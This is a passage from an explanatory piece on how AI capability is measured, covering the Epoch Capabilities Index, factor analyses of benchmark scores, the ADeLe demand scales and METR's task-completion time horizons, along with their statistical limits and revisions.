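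The scores don't completely determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so every prediction stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes has no effect either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set two numbers by hand, giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers for the program to estimate. The public ECI rescales the results so that two familiar models get round values. When the researchers tried other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates usually changed very little.

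On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The formula predicts that this gap raises the score on WinoGrande by only ten percentage points, from 83% to 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 5, the same gap would raise the score from 8% to 94%. The scale's main advantage over a plain average is that it treats both gains as the same difference in capability, while a plain average would treat the second as more than eight times as large.

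### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues checked the method by comparing the scores it predicts with the scores models actually got. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing a benchmark's average score. The average $R^2$ was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Across the whole dataset, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which means predictions typically missed by about ten percentage points.

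That's good for a method that describes each model with one number. But the ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other. The ECI easily separates GPT-5 from GPT-4, but it is much less reliable for ranking models with similar scores.

Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies were concentrating on different skills.

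Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's overall ECI with versions that use only software or only maths benchmarks. As of May 2026, recent Claude models still did better at software than their overall ECI implied, so someone using only the overall ECI to forecast when AI will automate programming could underestimate them. Their weakness in maths may be fading, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall ECI.

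"Difficulty" here also means only how hard a benchmark is for AI models, so a test that people find trivial can rank as very difficult if models keep failing it. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain because few models have done well on them, so most of the scores fall on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates how hard these tests are.

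### Why no way of combining scores is neutral

An index can change even when the questions and the models' answers stay the same. Suppose someone splits the invented maths test above into an algebra test and a geometry test, and each model gets its old maths score on both. If all four tests have equal weight, maths now makes up half the average instead of a third. Model A falls from 60 to 55 and model B rises from 58.7 to 61.5, so B now ranks above A.

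Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, because their method treats each benchmark score as one piece of evidence. They suggest using individual questions instead. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, but its weight would depend on how many questions it happens to have. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions and would get about 400 times the weight of a 40-question test, though nobody has shown that this ratio is right.

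A theorem about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, explains why a cleverer way of counting wins won't solve this. Treat each benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. A reasonable rule for combining the rankings should meet three conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall order whatever the individual rankings are.
- If one model beats another on every benchmark, it also comes out ahead overall.
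- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.

Arrow showed that with three or more models, the only rules that meet all three conditions copy the ranking from a single benchmark and ignore the rest. Win rates break the last condition, which is why adding C and D could put B ahead of A.

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A weighted average avoids this limit by also using the size of the scores, but then someone has to decide how many points of maths are worth a point of coding. The ECI infers something like this exchange rate from data, which is less arbitrary than choosing it by hand, but the result still depends on which benchmarks exist and which of them Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues say their own set probably leans towards maths and reasoning. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, and any addition can shift the balance between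 subjects.

### One audit on three indexes

Researchers who use an index can check whether their conclusions depend on which one they chose. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that test language models to find how far the models in those papers trailed the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured this gap with the ECI, then repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

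| Finding | ECI | Chatbot Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap behind the best available model | 10.45 points | 94.43 points | Above zero |
| Growth of the gap per year | 4.07 points | 28.8 points | Above zero |
| Median gap behind a stronger model from the same family | 12.63 points | 111.89 points | Zero |

All three indexes support the claims that papers test outdated models and that the gap is growing. The bottom row covers papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The gap between these weaker and stronger models appears on the ECI and Chatbot Arena but not on the Artificial Analysis index.

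The Artificial Analysis index doesn't necessarily contradict the ECI. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why so many of the comparisons were tied, and the cause may have been coarse scores or two models sharing one entry in the data. The ECI figure is also weaker than it looks. It couldn't have been negative, because the researchers included a paper only if the other model had a higher ECI. And 2,588 of the 4,014 papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the pair misses the 90-day limit by a day and the median falls to 8.54.

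The ECI and Chatbot Arena ratings have a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models, so they agree closely on which models are much better than others. But they can still rank a particular pair of models differently, and the correlation doesn't show how many Elo points correspond to one ECI point.

### The case for using an index anyway

The people who build these indexes acknowledge most of these problems. Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric is a more useful summary. Ho and colleagues write that one number "of course" can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They assumed it could in order to see how well the simplest version would work.

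They argue that combining scores this way works quite well. The method can track progress over years in which individual benchmarks came into use and were dropped, and its rankings broadly match people's experience of using the models. The second check is easy to pass, since almost any average would rank GPT-5 above its predecessor o3.

Their tests of the method's stability are more convincing. They refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The estimated pace of progress was 0.55 units a year with every benchmark included, and 95% of the refits gave between 0.43 and 0.64. To check whether AI companies had been training their models for the benchmarks they publicise, they compared those benchmarks with ones the companies ignore. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, which could easily be chance.

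This makes it unlikely that one or two odd benchmarks produced the whole trend. It can't rule out a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as a preference for tasks whose answers are easy to grade, because every random selection would include it. Epoch AI lets users build their own version of the ECI from the benchmarks they care about, so they can answer narrower questions or check how much Epoch AI's choices affect the result.

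## How many dimensions AI capability has

The ECI gives each model a single number. This loses little information if the best model at coding is usually also the best at maths, reading and everything else. But if models have different strengths, two with the same number could be good at quite different things. Researchers test which is closer to the truth by counting dimensions, meaning the fewest numbers per model needed to reproduce most of its benchmark scores.

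Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from pairs of benchmarks, using models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same field and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different fields, such as maths and coding.

### Principal components and factors

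Principal component analysis (PCA) combines benchmark scores into weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

If we give AI models a maths test and a coding test and rescale the scores on each to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. If the correlation between the tests is 0.8, the first component is the sum of the two scores and captures 1.8 of the 2, or 90%. The second is the difference between them and captures the other 10%, so one number per model is nearly enough. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would capture half the variance, so using only one would lose a lot. Statisticians call the variance that a component captures its eigenvalue.

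PCA treats all variation alike, including luck and the quirks of a single test. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each:

$$z_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

- $z_j$ is a model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$.
- $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the model's values on the $k$ factors, which are the latent variables behind the scores.
- $\lambda_{j1}$ is the loading of benchmark $j$ on the first factor, meaning how strongly that factor affects the score.
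- $e_j$ is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise.

Common variance is the part of the variance that comes from the factors. Researchers often report the first factor's share of it as a measure of how dominant that factor is.

The scores don't determine which way the axes point. An analyst can replace "maths" and "coding" with "overall ability" and "maths relative to coding" without changing any predictions, just as a map works equally well with its grid turned by 45 degrees. The names researchers give to factors are therefore interpretations, usually based on the benchmarks with the highest loadings.

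### Deciding how many factors to keep

Twelve benchmarks always produce twelve components, most of them tiny, so analysts need a rule for where to stop.

- **Kaiser's rule** keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, because a smaller one captures less than a single benchmark contributes. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, combined it with a second rule, which adds factors until they cover 85% of the variance.
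- **The scree test** plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stops where the curve flattens.
- **Parallel analysis** generates random data for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeps only the components that are larger than chance would produce. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, relied on this rule.
- **The Bayesian information criterion** rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that it favoured four factors on data for which the scree test, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis all kept one.

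Researchers can also write down several possible structures in advance and test which one fits best. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this with six.

The earliest studies already differed on how many dimensions AI capability has. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor. Estimates from later work span a wider range.

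| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | Test of a stated structure | 1 general |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 specific |
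| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Some of this disagreement comes from sample size. With 96 models, chance can produce a second eigenvalue of 1.57, so Zhu's second component, with an eigenvalue of 0.91, could not pass parallel analysis. With thousands of models, chance produces eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so parallel analysis can detect much weaker factors. Kearns's five factors may therefore be real without all being important.

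The eight factors are less secure. Completely random data for 60 models and 44 tasks would have more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, and Kaiser's rule would count each of them as a factor. Maimon and colleagues found that their factors barely changed when they left out one task at a time, and that all eight reappeared when they left out 30% of the models. But one of the eight, which they call social and ethical judgment, has no loading stronger than 0.38. They describe eight as a workable level of detail for their set of tasks, not the uniquely correct number. When they compared models with ratings on Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 0.73 for the average of the eight skills and about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. That comparison covers only 13 models, but it gives no sign that the eight skills predict voters' preferences better than a plain average does.

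The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, legal questions and bias tests, while most of Zhu's twelve benchmarks test science, coding or work with software tools.

### One large factor and a smaller one called Claudiness

The studies agree more about how much the first dimension matters than about how many others there are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average of the benchmark scores.

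The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called Claudiness. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data by copying from similar models, which may have made both patterns look tidier than they are. Still, the component matches what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities.

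Zhu found an even more dominant first dimension in scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but the main results use only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance. Zhu used three factors here, although the rule chosen in advance called for one, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition.

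A dominant factor can still leave out useful information. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, focusing on four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

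That result came from ridge regression, a linear method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did clearly worse than the average. Zhu reasonably gives more weight to the linear results because those methods made the smallest errors, but the original plan hadn't specified a method. The three factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks, so the information missing from the average isn't specific to economic tasks. A forecaster predicting scores on a particular benchmark can get most of the available accuracy from a single index, and might gain a little from several factors.

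### What a shared time trend can do

Models from 2026 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything. Any two benchmarks that cover both years will therefore rank models in much the same order, even if they test unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, benchmarks tend to show higher correlations when they cover models with a wide range of release dates.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a model's score on benchmark $j$ is

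$$s_j = 2t + e_j$$

where $t$ is the model's release date and $e_j$ is noise, independent of the date and of the noise on every other benchmark. Both have a variance of 1. No common ability links the benchmarks, and each one simply improves over time. Then

$$\text{Var}(s_j) = 2^2 \times 1 + 1 = 5, \qquad \text{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = 2^2 \times 1 = 4, \qquad \text{Corr}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

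Every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8. With twelve benchmarks, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is $1 + 11 \times 0.8 = 9.8$, so the first principal component captures 82% of the variance.

These invented numbers closely resemble the real ones in Zhu's data, where the average rank correlation is 0.79, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 and the first component captures 79.4% of the variance. A large first component therefore doesn't prove that a common ability exists.

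In the invented example, release date would explain 98% of the variation in the first component, and subtracting its effect from every score would leave only noise. In Zhu's real data, date explains only about half of the variation in the first factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). After Zhu subtracted the linear effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. So models released at the same time also seem to differ in overall strength. This makes sense because companies often release a large and a small version of a model together.

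The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

The part that tracks release date includes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods, so removing it as an error would also be a mistake. Forecasters need it because it is the trend they extend, although someone choosing between two models released this month can ignore it.

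Bigger models do better at most things, which accounts for some, but not all, of the correlation between scores on different tests. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download, and looked at their scores on 19 sets of problems, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores that each model's size would predict.

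Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is illusory, a stand-in for model size. In his standard analysis, one factor held 72% of the common variance. He then added model size to the analysis and transformed the scores to undo the S-shaped curve that links ability to results. The largest factor's share dropped to 41%, and the second factor's was 36%. But when he transformed the scores without adding size, the shares were 41% and 37%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference.

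It isn't clear why the transformation had this effect. In Zhu's data, a similar one raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The transformation may magnify small, accidental differences between models that score near guessing level, which would matter more on a leaderboard with many weak models.

### One deep ability or many improved together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay to improve every ability.

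Benchmark scores look roughly the same whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones. As the calculation above shows, if companies spend more on every ability each year, the separate abilities all rise over time, and factor analysis produces one strong factor.

The difference matters for forecasts about work that no benchmark covers. Suppose someone wants to predict when AI will be able to read damaged eighteenth-century land registers, and no company trains models for that. In a deep world, progress on the ECI is good evidence that this skill is improving too, but in a contingent world it may hardly improve until somebody pays for it. A slowdown in AI investment would also slow progress more in a contingent world, because each improvement has to be paid for separately.

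History has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and office tasks and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view. Neither is conclusive, because specialised data might also improve other skills.

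Hardy and colleagues found signs of both a general ability and separate abilities when they analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their preferred statistical model has one general factor that affects every question, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted hidden answers better than a model with a single factor, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

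The general factor rose steadily with model size. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but lower on the factor specific to a test of loosely defined reasoning. If the training caused both differences, improving one ability can weaken another, which wouldn't happen if there were only one ability to improve.

Many entries on that leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so its 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would. The more flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence for the particular factors they named.

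A better test would use a skill that developers haven't trained for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark whose questions aren't in the training data and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If they do, that is evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

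Developers could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model, giving one of them extra practice only in coding, and comparing the copies on chemistry, translation and legal questions. Large gains in those subjects would support the deep explanation for that model. The result could well differ between pairs of skills, since practice at coding may help with logic puzzles much more than with translation.

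### Why people don't fit on the same axis

The single axis fails much more clearly in comparisons between models and people than in comparisons among models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

The ECI's formula places the average person and a model on a single line, where a higher capability raises the expected score on every benchmark. It can therefore predict that the person will beat the model at both puzzles and science, or lose at both, but it can't predict a win at one and a loss at the other.

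An extended version of the ECI, from September 2026, rates each model on four abilities instead of one. It also rates nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Its builders also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

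They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other puzzles | About level with a skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced maths | Above every human group | Already passed |
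| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | Reaching a skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and knowledge tests | Unknown | None |

The four axes predict scores left out of the calculation much better than one axis does. A single scale could also hide that experts still seem to be ahead at unfamiliar puzzles, because models have an enormous lead in scientific knowledge. The science benchmarks reward broad recall, so the best model's score of 94.6% on one of them, GPQA Diamond, doesn't make it a better scientist than the experts it beats. A skilled generalist scores 22% on that benchmark, which is worse than guessing among its four options.

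The data are too thin to determine four abilities on their own. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the builders ran the calculation repeatedly without further assumptions, it produced two different sets of axes. They therefore assumed that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, by an amount that grows with the time between them. The runs all agreed on the axes only when both assumptions were included. With three axes instead of four, the runs still gave two different answers under the same assumptions.

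The second assumption makes the forecasts somewhat circular. The original ECI method doesn't use release dates, but the four-axis version assumes that models improve over time and is then used to measure how fast they improve. The forecasts limit this problem by mainly using models with well-estimated abilities, and strong evidence can outweigh the assumption. The forecasts also leave out legacy question answering, where recent models have hardly any scores.

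Even then, the runs differed in where they placed people. Six of the ten produced the dates in the table. The other four fitted the scores equally well but put the human groups so much lower on the agentic axis that models would soon pass them all. Those four also put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. The main result has AI overtaking a committee of experts at long tasks in mid-2027, but the same scores also support an earlier date, and the uncertainty ranges extend years later. Better data on how people perform at agentic tasks would narrow the range of dates, since the human positions on that axis rest on a handful of measurements.

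### Eighteen abilities chosen in advance

Some researchers think extracting dimensions from scores is the wrong approach. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts with a fixed list of abilities instead. The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests, whereas AI has neither advantage.

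The first objection is important because factor analysis detects an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. Grammar won't appear as a factor if every model in the sample can write grammatical English, and long-term learning won't appear if no model can learn from yesterday's mistakes. The next generation of models may differ in these abilities, which would change the factors. The ADeLe Team makes a similar complaint about the ECI, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks included in it.

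*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the alternative, with 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

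In one classic test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers checked that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, then used it to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then tested 15 AI models and estimated the level of each demand that each model could handle. If there were only four abilities, for example, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. A model's levels don't depend on which other models are tested, so they stay the same when new models are added.

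The profiles also show that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering. More surprisingly, social understanding improved in these models too.

The ADeLe Team reports that the scales can predict which questions a model will answer correctly, even on tasks left out of the predictor's training. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor assigns the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

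The claim that language models have only one to three abilities and the claim that their abilities are uneven conflict less than the team thinks. Models can still differ in other ways when one factor captures three-quarters of the common variance. A whole generation of models can also share the same uneven profile compared with people, which no analysis of models alone would detect.

The 18 scales describe differences between questions, so they don't show that models differ in 18 independent ways. Arithmetic and chemistry make different demands, but if every company improves both at once, models' levels on the two will rise together. One number may be enough for a rough ranking of models, but explaining why a model fails at a task requires the detailed list of demands.

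Choosing abilities in advance also raises again the problem of deciding what belongs on the list. The ADeLe Team answers that the initial choice matters less than whether the scales predict results, since researchers can keep the ones that do. Researchers can therefore test the list in a way they can't test a definition of intelligence, although scales that predict results on benchmark questions may not predict performance in a job.

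The main limitation for forecasting is that the published profiles cover only 15 models and stop early. The newest OpenAI model included is o1, released in 2024. Extending the profiles to later models would let forecasters see whether reasoning, knowledge and social understanding are improving at the same pace.

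## Human task time as a yardstick

METR's time horizon places tasks and models on a single scale based on how long the tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version had 170, from three sets called SWAA (very short software tasks), HCAST and RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning). Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can check the result.

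The parts of a long task have to depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, since each fix can reveal a new problem.

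METR then pays professionals in these fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as 4 hours long ($\sqrt{2 \times 8}$) instead of 5. If METR has no reliable timing, it normally uses an expert's estimate.

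Next, the model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

- $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task.
- $t$ is the task's length in human time.
- $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% horizon.
- $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
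- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses.

The formula closely resembles the ECI's, with $\log h$ as the model's capability and $\log t$ as the task's difficulty. But the ECI estimates difficulty from how well models do, while METR measures it by how long the task takes people. METR can therefore fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the others' scores.

Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

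$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

On the first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so $(1/4)^{1/\beta} = 27/289$. Taking logarithms gives $1/\beta = \ln(289/27)/\ln 4 \approx 1.71$, so $\beta$ is about 0.58.

That is a flat curve, with each doubling of task length reducing the odds of success by only about a third. Tasks therefore have to be almost 11 times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. If $\beta$ were 1, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes.

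The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task and puts its 99% horizon at less than ten seconds. The second figure is unreliable. One of the paper's main authors writes in METR's notes on the method's limits that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so a model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

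The 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success at its horizon is even only on average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

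### Why forecasters took it up

Hours of work are much easier to interpret than points on an index. They have a true zero and a fixed unit, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one, though it may not take twice the capability. The scale has no ceiling in principle, because someone can always write a longer task. METR's series runs from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of seconds, to models that can do a day's work.

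When METR announced the method in 2025, it reported that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR suggested that agents fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the knowledge for a single step.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

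In its notes, METR defends the long-run trend much more firmly than any single horizon measurement. The margin of error on a horizon has typically been a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Suppose horizons double every 200 days, and an analyst compares two models released 2,000 days apart, a true gap of ten doublings. If the newer model's measured horizon is twice what it should be, the analyst counts eleven doublings and gets a doubling time of 182 days, which is close to the true value. With models released 400 days apart, the same error turns two doublings into three, giving a doubling time of 133 days. Errors that hardly affect a six-year trend can therefore make progress appear to have accelerated over the past year.

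### New tasks and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these six.

| Model | 50% horizon on the first suite (minutes) | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
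| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10 times to about 17 times. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

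METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, but found that this explained relatively little of the change. It thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is probably distributed slightly differently. It considers the new suite better overall, and the new doubling times fall within the old margins of error where it calculated them. Still, much of the extra speed came from the choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's response to the release, put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that AGI could be around three years away.

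The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. If those estimates tend to be too high, recent models will get horizons that are too long. GPT-4's horizon won't change much, because it depends on short tasks, so progress will seem to have sped up. METR's notes credit this worry to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

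The extra tasks narrowed the margin of error for Opus 4.5. The upper end of its 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or about 12 hours. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although the time horizon has no upper limit in principle, any set of tasks can measure it only up to a point, and long tasks are expensive to build and to time.

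METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This longer doubling time, about 110 days compared with the earlier estimate of 89, doesn't show that progress has slowed, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

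### How the analysis affects the horizon

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its program had penalized steep slopes, a common technique for preventing extreme estimates, and this made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated their horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The slope of 0.58 for Opus 4.5 comes from the earlier fits, so it is probably a little too low.

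The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the assumed curve matters. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours after the correction. METR then recalculated it as if the model had succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. This was strictly better than the model's real performance, but the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours.

On the fitted curve, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time. When Opus 4.6 fails a few of them, the curve has to flatten to fit those failures, and it then stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence at the far end to correct this. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than 2 hours. Someone who looked only at the 50% horizon would think the model had got worse.

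METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all the models the same slope. This suggests that estimating a separate $\beta$ for each model adds more noise than information.

A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and most models' horizons barely change when METR leaves those tasks out. But Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop is mostly noise, because so few tasks are informative.

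The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length helps put it among the longest. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size.

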